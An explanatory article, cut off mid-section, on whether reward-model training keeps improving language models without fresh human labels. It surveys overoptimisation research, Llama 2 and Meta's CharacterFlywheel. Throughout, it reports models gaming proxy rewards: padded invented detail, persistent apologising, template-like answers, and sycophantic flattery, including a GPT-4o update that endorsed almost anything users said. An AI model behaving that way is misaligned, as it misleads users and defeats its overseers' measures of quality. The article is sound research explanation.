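# Can language models keep improving without new human feedback?

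## What does it mean for a model to improve without new human feedback?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To answer a prompt, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The early stages of training use text that people wrote. A later stage usually uses people's judgements about which of the model's answers are better. These judgements are the "human feedback" in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

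Collecting human judgements of a model's answers is slow and expensive. Many people claim that developers can never stop, because a model tuned for long enough on one batch of judgements stops improving or gets worse until people judge some of its newer answers. Testing this claim requires knowing where in the process developers use the judgements.

### One prompt, two answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over a very large body of text from the web, books and code, and adjust its weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Given the prompt "Why does ice float on water?", a pretrained network may continue with an answer or with four more questions, as on a school worksheet, since both kinds of continuation occur in its training text.

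In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the network trains on those answers with the same next-token objective until it reliably responds to questions with answers. Suppose the model now gives one of two answers to the ice prompt, A 40% of the time and B 60%. Answer A is that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid. Answer B, given with equal confidence, is that ice floats because cold things rise. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning the probability distribution over answers that it defines for each prompt. For the ice prompt, the policy assigns 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B.

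A person now reads both answers and marks A as the better one. This mark is called a preference label, and it records which answer the person preferred, but not by how much or why.

Nobody can read every answer that the rest of training will produce, so developers use the labels to train a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number r. For each labelled pair, training lowers the loss

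−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. The 0.69 is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would choose A. With the two scores swapped the loss would be 1.17, and the correction to the weights would be larger. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score has meaning only beside the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

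In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the person. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of A and B, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so A gets +1 and B gets −1, and the update makes A more likely and B less likely. Two scores only 0.08 apart would also give +1 and −1. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the differences from the mean are all zero, so the scores don't shift the policy.

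Developers usually add a brake. They maximise the expected score minus a penalty,

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the current policy, of log(current probability / starting probability). It is zero while the policy has not moved and grows as the policy drifts away. The number β sets how much drift costs. With only two possible answers the best policy can be worked out by hand: multiply each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescale so that they sum to one. With β = 1, answer A rises from 40% to about 60%, at a divergence of 0.08. With β = 0.2 it rises to about 97%, at a divergence of 0.78. Real answers are far too numerous to add up this way, so algorithms estimate the divergence token by token from the answers they sample.

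KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so the penalty is the same for a move towards wrong answers as for an equally long move towards right ones. The reward model alone determines the direction. Suppose that after thousands of steps the policy starts producing an answer C that no one has labelled. C has a correct first sentence followed by three paragraphs of invented detail. If the labellers tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may well give C a 2.0, above A, and training then moves the policy towards C. The proxy reward (the score) goes up while the true reward (the quality the score is meant to measure) goes down, a failure that researchers call overoptimisation.

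### Three readings of the claim

In this pipeline, people supply preference labels once, before reinforcement learning starts, and every step after that runs without new human feedback. The dispute is therefore about how long those steps keep improving the model, and people who say "not for long" can mean at least three things.

They may mean that true quality falls at later steps. A long run with no fresh labels would count against this if the late versions of the model did at least as well as the earlier ones in an independent evaluation. That evaluation could use people who had no part in the original labelling, or a test with known answers. A rising score from the reward model is no evidence either way, as answer C shows. Neither is a short run, because an experiment that ends at step 2,000 can't detect a decline that starts at step 10,000.

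A milder version of the claim is only that the gains stop. Independent measurements that keep rising past the predicted ceiling would be evidence against it. A flat curve alone would not establish it, because missing labels must also be the cause of the stall. A model can stall because it already answers all its training prompts well, or because its test scores are at the maximum. To test this, an experimenter has to start two runs from the same point and give fresh labels to only one. If both stall together, missing labels did not cause the stall.

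The narrowest version is that the limit comes from using a fixed, learned reward model, rather than from training without people in general. It is compatible with either a decline or a plateau. It also predicts that the limit should move or disappear if developers update the reward model automatically or replace it with an automatic checker, such as a test suite for code. It would count against this version if runs with those changes failed at about the same point, or if a frozen reward model kept helping however long training continued.

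Evidence for one of these versions does not necessarily support another. An experiment in which a frozen reward model fails supports the narrow claim, but people often cite it as evidence for the much broader claim that models cannot improve without human help. That broader claim is hard even to state without first defining what counts as help.

### No new labels, but plenty of people

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves its own abilities without continuous human supervision. The definition allows help from teacher models, reward models, critics and checkers, as long as the process runs by itself once people have started it. A single round of refinement does not qualify, because each round has to build on the results of the one before.

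They want such a loop because expert labels are expensive and do not scale well, and because human judgement may stop being informative once a model is as good as the people judging it. Almost anyone can choose between answers A and B about ice, but far fewer people can choose between two forty-page proofs, and they will make more mistakes.

A run without new preference labels can still draw on people in a number of places:

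- Pretraining text. People wrote most of it, including the physics that makes answer A possible in the first place.
- Seed examples, such as the handwritten answers of supervised fine-tuning or a few worked solutions that show the model a format.
- Prompts. Somebody decided to ask about ice, and the choice of questions has a large influence on what can improve.
- Reference answers. A program can compare a model's result with the answer key to a mathematics problem. No person looks at the output, but a person's knowledge may sit in the key.
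- Written principles, for instance a rule that accurate answers beat confident ones, which a second model then applies to A and B.
- Checkers. People write the test suites, proof checkers and simulators, and decide what passes.
- Evaluation. People choose what "better" means, build the test that measures it and pick which version of the model to keep.

The last of these is easy to overlook. If a team trains on no human labels but compares twenty versions of its model on a test that people graded and keeps the best, it has still used a small amount of human feedback to select the model.

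Yang, Fu and colleagues sort training schemes into five levels by how much people must keep contributing. At L0, a person judges each answer. At L1, a reusable evaluator applies human criteria, as in RLHF with a frozen reward model. At L2, rewards no longer come from human evaluation, and at L3, tasks and training environments no longer depend on continued human design either. L4 is an idealised loop in which policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. Even at L4, Yang, Fu and colleagues expect human intent to enter through objectives, initial data, tools, safety constraints and independent audits. The levels describe who does the work during training, not how much human knowledge went in beforehand or how good the resulting model is. In these terms, the common claim is that training cannot stay at L1 for long without returning to L0 for more labels.

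### Where the improvement has to come from

Moving up the ladder removes a source of information, and something else has to make up for it. Users of the forum LessWrong discussed this point after one of them, jco, posted *Planning in LLMs* on 4 December 2023. The post compares language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

AlphaGo's training has much in common with a language model's. Its first networks learned to predict the next move in games between experts, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Reinforcement learning then improved one of them through games against its own earlier versions, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without any search, that network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. A separate value network learned to predict who would win from a given position, and jco likens it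 to the reward model in RLHF. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no expert games and learned from self-play alone. That would be extremely difficult for a language model, jco thought, because people would have to rank strings of gibberish at the start of training, though jco suggested that another language model might do the ranking.

A commenter replied that this would not produce an equivalent of AlphaZero, the version that also learned chess and shogi. The commenter wrote that the most important question about any scheme that is supposed to let a system improve itself is "where does improvement come from?" Either the system acquires new data, in which case one can ask what data and from whom, or it uses computation to extract what it already holds implicitly.

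Go is a special case in which computing more is the same as collecting more data, because the tree of possible games contains everything about Go and AlphaZero searches it with a perfect simulator. MuZero, a later system, searches with a learned model of the game. That model may be missing a rule, but MuZero also plays real games from time to time, which expose and correct the error. A frozen reward model is roughly like MuZero's learned model without the real games, since nothing in the training run corrects its errors.

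Language has no counterpart to the game tree. The commenter argued that a new model trained from scratch only on an existing model's verdicts would learn no facts about the world that the existing model lacked, and would have no long computation to learn from either. It would probably learn to produce some very specific gibberish that the existing model rates highly. When jco pointed to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, whose third version trained largely on data produced by the second, the commenter replied that real audio was still coming in. If each version instead trained on text that the previous one generated from nothing, the seventh would not be much better than the third.

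Self-distillation, which means training a model on its own outputs, falls under computation. If the model from the ice example reasons at length before it answers, it may reach answer A far more often than 40% of the time. Training it on those answers teaches it to give A straight away. The model learns nothing new about ice, but it can now reach the answer with a short computation instead of a long one. This is valuable because, as jco noted, a model that gets to the same point in 64 tokens is more powerful than one that needs 256.

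Another commenter, faul_sname, conceded that the gain is bounded but saw no reason for the bound to be low in practice. The commenter gave the example of training a model to recover from errors in reasoning. The model takes a valid argument, describes a mistake that someone might make in it, and writes a version containing that mistake. It then tries to find the first error in a faulty argument and recover from it, and the attempt is compared with the valid original. Good cases go into the next training set. The scheme works because the correct version exists beforehand, and faul_sname expected it to keep working for as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one.

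The response in the thread granted that such gains were real and were part of why language models worked as well as they did, but claimed that self-distillation stops working after two or three rounds. After that, it predicted, the model either stops improving or degenerates as it trains on its own worsening outputs. The proposed reason is that once training has taught a model to produce only outputs it rates as good, its ratings no longer distinguish between them. Group Relative Policy Optimization has the same problem when all the scores in a group are equal.

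The thread cites no experiment for "two or three", and "thus far" ties the number to the methods of 2023. It also treats theorem proving as a somewhat separate niche with its own difficulties. On this view, language models mainly lacked a way to choose which new data to collect. An earlier proposal in the thread was for a model to build a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain premise on which the most conclusions depend, and ask a person about it. This uses new human feedback, but each answer settles many questions at once, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how much a model depends on people.

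By January 2025, the pseudonymous writer gwern was describing a similar loop as a working method. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, gwern suggested that much of the point of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was to produce training data for its successors. If a session eventually reaches the right answer, its dead ends can be removed to leave a clean example for training the next model. This requires a way to establish that the answer was right. A short program can check a sum, but checking a response to the ice prompt takes a person, a reference answer, or another model, and using another model raises the question of where its judgement came from.

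## Why does a fixed reward model stop helping as the model improves?

A frozen reward model learns from people's labels on answers that an early version of the policy wrote. Its scores are fairly reliable for answers that resemble the labelled ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and after enough steps most of its answers resemble none of the labelled ones. The reward model then scores them by extending patterns from the old answers to the new ones. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

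Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much a mismatch of this kind can reduce accuracy. They trained a reward model on answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, instead of answers from the policy they planned to train. The reward model ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs from that policy, where guessing would give 50%.

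Training makes these errors more harmful because it favours high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Good answers that the reward model underrates become rarer while overrated answers become more common, and the next update starts from a policy that already produces more overrated answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, its rewards rose, and training eventually collapsed.

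Even without distribution shift, the scores of selected answers overstate their quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better on average, because the other point comes from noise. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can shrink the gains from selection but can't reverse them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this argument to conclude that a decline in quality must have another cause, and expected distribution shift to be the main one. Its example is a learned preference for long answers, like the one that gave answer C its high score.

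Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on held-out examples of the same task. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an overoptimised policy has become better at the task it was given, which is to score well. Its scores rise on held-out prompts too, but they no longer reflect what users want. Testing the policy on held-out prompts therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model does the scoring. Testing the reward model on held-out labelled pairs doesn't reveal it either, because those pairs also come from the early policy.

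### Replacing people with a larger model

Finding where true quality starts to fall requires measuring it throughout optimisation, which is expensive when people do the measuring. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured it for policies optimised to different degrees against one reward model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. As optimisation increased, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences.

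To make such measurements cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to track the true reward.

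They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

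reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. Roughly, α measures how much true reward each unit of movement brings at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. The reinforcement-learning formula was the best fit among several they tried. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start.

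With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the reinforcement-learning formula (values chosen only for illustration), the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, is 0.5 − 0.5 log d. The slope is zero when log d = 1, so true reward peaks at d = e.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 (e) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 (e²) | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a divergence of 54.6, the policy's true reward has fallen back to its starting value, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues also found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of the divergence, grows roughly in proportion to steps. If true reward on this curve peaks at step 1,000, the gain is gone by about step 2,700.

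The curve is an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less smooth. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

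Most people would prefer the sponge, so even the gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The design also leaves out cases where human labels don't match what people want. Lambert describes one from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o using several signals, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version endorsed almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. More ratings of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

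### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement-learning runs, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α barely changed. A lower β can change the peak substantially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labeled comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score, but training four times on the same ones did not.

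*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed a formula for how the number of labels limits the gain in true reward. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of n random answers beats the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of roughly log n, so true reward can grow at most with the square root of the divergence. Labels also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others, so no policy can gain more than it would by always finding the best of those answers. The lower of the two limits applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, KL).

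Aouad and colleagues tested their formula's prediction that peak true reward rises linearly with √log M, where M is the number of labelled comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, √log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, against 57% for a line in M itself. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They trained no policy, but selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and all their comparisons used answers from the starting policy. The formula therefore describes the value of a larger first batch of labels, and labels on a later policy's answers may help more.

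Making the policy larger changed little in the 2022 experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

The KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. In effect, the penalty stopped the run early, which can still be useful to a developer who doesn't know where true reward peaks. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

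### Does it help to drop the reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the reward model's loss from the first section, but replaces the score r with

β log(current probability / starting probability),

where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. The policy thus acts as its own reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.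 The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n fitted them about equally well.

This kind of DPO never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers, so the explanation has to be different. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the labelled pairs constrain the policy too little. To apply a version of their argument to the ice prompt, suppose one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is then lowest whenever A and B keep their starting ratio of 2 to 3. Their probabilities could be 40% and 60%, or 0.04% and 0.06%, with the other 99.9% on answer C, which nobody has judged. The loss compares only labelled answers with each other, so it does not stop probability from moving to unlabelled ones. In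 a small simulated task, the researchers found that all three methods moved probability to unlabelled answers.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer models show the same pattern as the models in these experiments, which are small and old by current standards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. gpt-4o-mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to separate benchmark questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from gpt-4o-mini for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

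A judge's strictness alone would lower the whole curve without changing its shape, but errors that change along with the policy could change the shape. The researchers therefore also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing with frozen judges of up to 14 billion parameters and a gold judge of 32 billion. They used an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories and the frozen judge picks the winner of each pair. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed more often with the gold judge on held-out stories. But judges that answered immediately produced better policies, as rated by the gold judge, in seven of eight matched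 settings. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points (a rating computed from wins and losses) between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not explain the worse results.

Two of their results seem to conflict with what Gao and colleagues found in 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the smallest policies peaked near the end of the run of about 460 steps, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. Larger policies may therefore peak sooner, though Gao and colleagues located peaks by divergence instead of by step, and a larger policy might simply diverge more per step. In the newer runs, weakening the penalty across the tested range also raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so a strong penalty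 mostly limited real gains there.

The gold ratings may not be a reliable measure of story quality. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, which few human readers would count as good creative writing. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred those from the runs with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

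Training with an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among sampled answers, in which true reward can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the same answers that optimisation favours. The six best configurations in the creative-writing study all peaked within roughly the last 40 steps, too late to show whether a fall would have followed. There is good evidence that a frozen, learned reward often leads to worse answers if training goes on long enough, but no evidence that this happens at a particular number of steps.

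### What ensembles repair

A single reward model may overrate certain answers, and an obvious remedy is to use several. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance in the best setting).

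Suppose all five reward models give the correct answer A a score of 1.2. Four of them give the padded answer C a 2.0, and the fifth gives it −1.0. C's mean score is 1.4, so C beats A when answers are ranked by the mean. A wins when they are ranked by the lowest score, which is −1.0 for C, or by the penalised mean, which is 0.68 for C.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, overoptimisation occurred with the ensemble's plain mean but not with its lowest score or penalised mean. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 steps. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The KL penalty was more useful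 here than the 2022 results suggest, because the ensemble had already removed some of the errors.

But if all five reward models give C a 2.0, all three rules do too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this happens in practice. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because the members made similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this limit mathematically. Averaging cancels errors specific to one judge but doesn't remove errors common to all of them, and these shared errors produce no disagreement that could reveal them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluator models gave a smoother reward than a single one, but late in training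 that reward still rose while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell.

Reward models trained on the same labels all lack the information those labels leave out. Combining them in an ensemble can extend the useful part of a training run, but it adds no information about the language model's new answers. That information would have to come from new labels or some other way of correcting the reward model.

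### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers too similarly, even if it ranks them correctly. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so a reward model that gives the better answer 0.801 and the worse one 0.800 is counted as correct. But in ordinary reinforcement learning, such a small gap hardly changes the policy. Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" for the spread of scores over the answers a policy is likely to give. They proved that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

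To test this, they took the large reward model that served as ground truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed model was still perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, and it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Some of those models even beat the unsqueezed ground truth, whose variance was 0.26, during the first couple of passes through the prompts. They later lost that advantage because gains in the true reward level off sooner, and may reverse, when a policy is trained on a flawed reward.

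The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's, and that the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. They compared different starting models, but the scores could plausibly converge in the same way as a single model trains. Early in training, answers to the ice prompt range from right to wrong, and their scores are far apart. Once nearly every answer gives the correct explanation, the remaining differences concern finer points that the old labels may never have covered, and the scores become similar. Group Relative Policy Optimization would scale the small gaps back up, but it would scale up the reward model's errors by the same factor. The policy could then stop improving without getting worse, which is the milder version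 of the common claim.

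## How much does fresh human feedback add?

Two projects at Meta collected fresh labels for successive versions of a chat model and described the process in detail, but neither reports a direct comparison of matched runs with and without fresh labels. A simulation with much smaller models comes closer to that comparison.

### Weekly labels for Llama 2

Meta built the chat version of its Llama 2 model using labels that annotators produced in weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, about eight times as many as OpenAI's public summarisation dataset contains.

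Annotators compared answers from the latest version of the model before each round of tuning, to limit distribution shift. Touvron and colleagues expected the reward model to lose accuracy quickly without these new comparisons, but they report no experiment that omitted them.

Meta used the labels in training five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth, it used rejection sampling, which means sampling several answers and training on the best one, and after that it added ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Meta's own reward models, the chat model overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety by the third version. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, though the last version still won more than 60% of the comparisons. Human raters put the two about level on helpfulness, with the largest Llama model winning 36% of comparisons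 and tying 31.5%.

The third version, whose training answers all came from the second, also lost some skills. The researchers noticed that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, they added the best answers from every earlier version to the training data. They report that this solved the problem, but give no figures. Fresh labels had not prevented the loss, probably because a reward model can only choose among the answers it gets, and the second version may have written few good rhymes.

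Llama 2 is weak evidence of how much fresh labels added, because the total number of labels grew at the same time. Reward models trained on more of the weekly batches were more accurate, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. The reinforcement learning runs were short, at 200 to 400 steps, and the researchers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They checked for overoptimisation with a second reward model trained on public data, found none, and suspected that the repeated updates had helped. But runs that short might not have shown overoptimisation with an old reward model either.

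### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

A later Meta project measured the loss of accuracy that the Llama 2 team had expected. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. In static tasks, they ranked possible final answers to an existing conversation. In interactive tasks, they chatted with the character and ranked two answers at every turn. Meta periodically trained new reward models on all the labels collected by then.

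The table below gives the accuracy of four of these reward models on four batches of labels from 2024. Each cell shows the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranked the same way as the annotators, first for static tasks and then for interactive tasks.

| Trained on labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
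| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

Less than four weeks later, the September reward model ranked only 57.2% of static pairs in the October batch correctly and did no better than chance on interactive pairs. Each time Meta added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 17 points.

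These gains don't seem to come just from having more labels. Three further batches raised accuracy on the September static pairs only from 72.5% to 74.2%. If the September reward model's main problem had been too few labels, the later batches should have helped more on those pairs. Most of the improvement they brought was only on newer batches.

But the users' conversations and the questions put to annotators changed between batches, along with the model's answers. Nie and colleagues changed the specific questions as new failures and features appeared, although they say they kept the guidelines largely consistent. If annotators start paying attention to whether an answer follows a stock template, they may prefer a different answer from the same pair, and an old reward model's ranking will no longer match theirs even if the policy hasn't changed.

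The table gives little support to another possible explanation, that answer pairs became harder to tell apart. As a policy improves, more of its pairs may differ only negligibly, and accuracy would then fall for any reward model. In the Llama 2 project, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs with a "significantly better" answer but only 54.7% of those with a negligible difference. But the December reward model did about as well on the December batch as on the earlier ones, so the newer pairs don't look harder in themselves.

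That argument assumes that the test pairs were not also training pairs, which the table's description does not specify. If they were, memorisation could account for part of the higher accuracy. A separate experiment by Nie and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They had three annotators label each pair in a subset, then split the pairs into training and test sets. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised accuracy on test labels chosen the same way only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. These gains are far smaller than 12 to 17 points, though the experiment may also have used far fewer labels.

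### What the live tests measured

Meta also tested each version on users after the public launch in July 2024. For seven days, one randomly chosen group talked to the new version and another to the existing one. Meta compared the groups on breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, how much people used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement. Version 14, one of the most successful, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

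The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of users' conversations, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overoptimised the reward model. From then on they treated any win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions improved engagement again. So regular labelling didn't prevent overoptimisation within a single round.

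The live tests compared whole versions, so they can't show how much of each gain came from new labels. Some of the gains came from new features. Letting characters generate images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting them send images without being asked was the main source of a further 2.1% gain in version 10.

Nie and colleagues isolated one kind of freshness by training the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on users' conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The conversations served as prompts and needed no labels, so recent human input can be valuable even when it contains no judgements about which answer is better.

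Users also give free feedback through thumbs-up buttons and emoji reactions, but this proved risky to use as a reward. People often skipped the button when a character asked a useful clarifying question and pressed it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers and flattery. The team used its predictions only to help select training examples, and relied on paid annotators for the main reward.

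Higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean better answers. A character can keep people chatting by being more helpful, but also by being more flattering or harder to leave. Some measures of quality improved alongside engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But general abilities suffered. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model that Nie and colleagues used as a baseline. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the baseline. The annotators were rating social chat, so their labels couldn't be expected to preserve skills that rarely came up in it.

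### Fresh labels or more labels?

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated labelling, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

Each experiment had four rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

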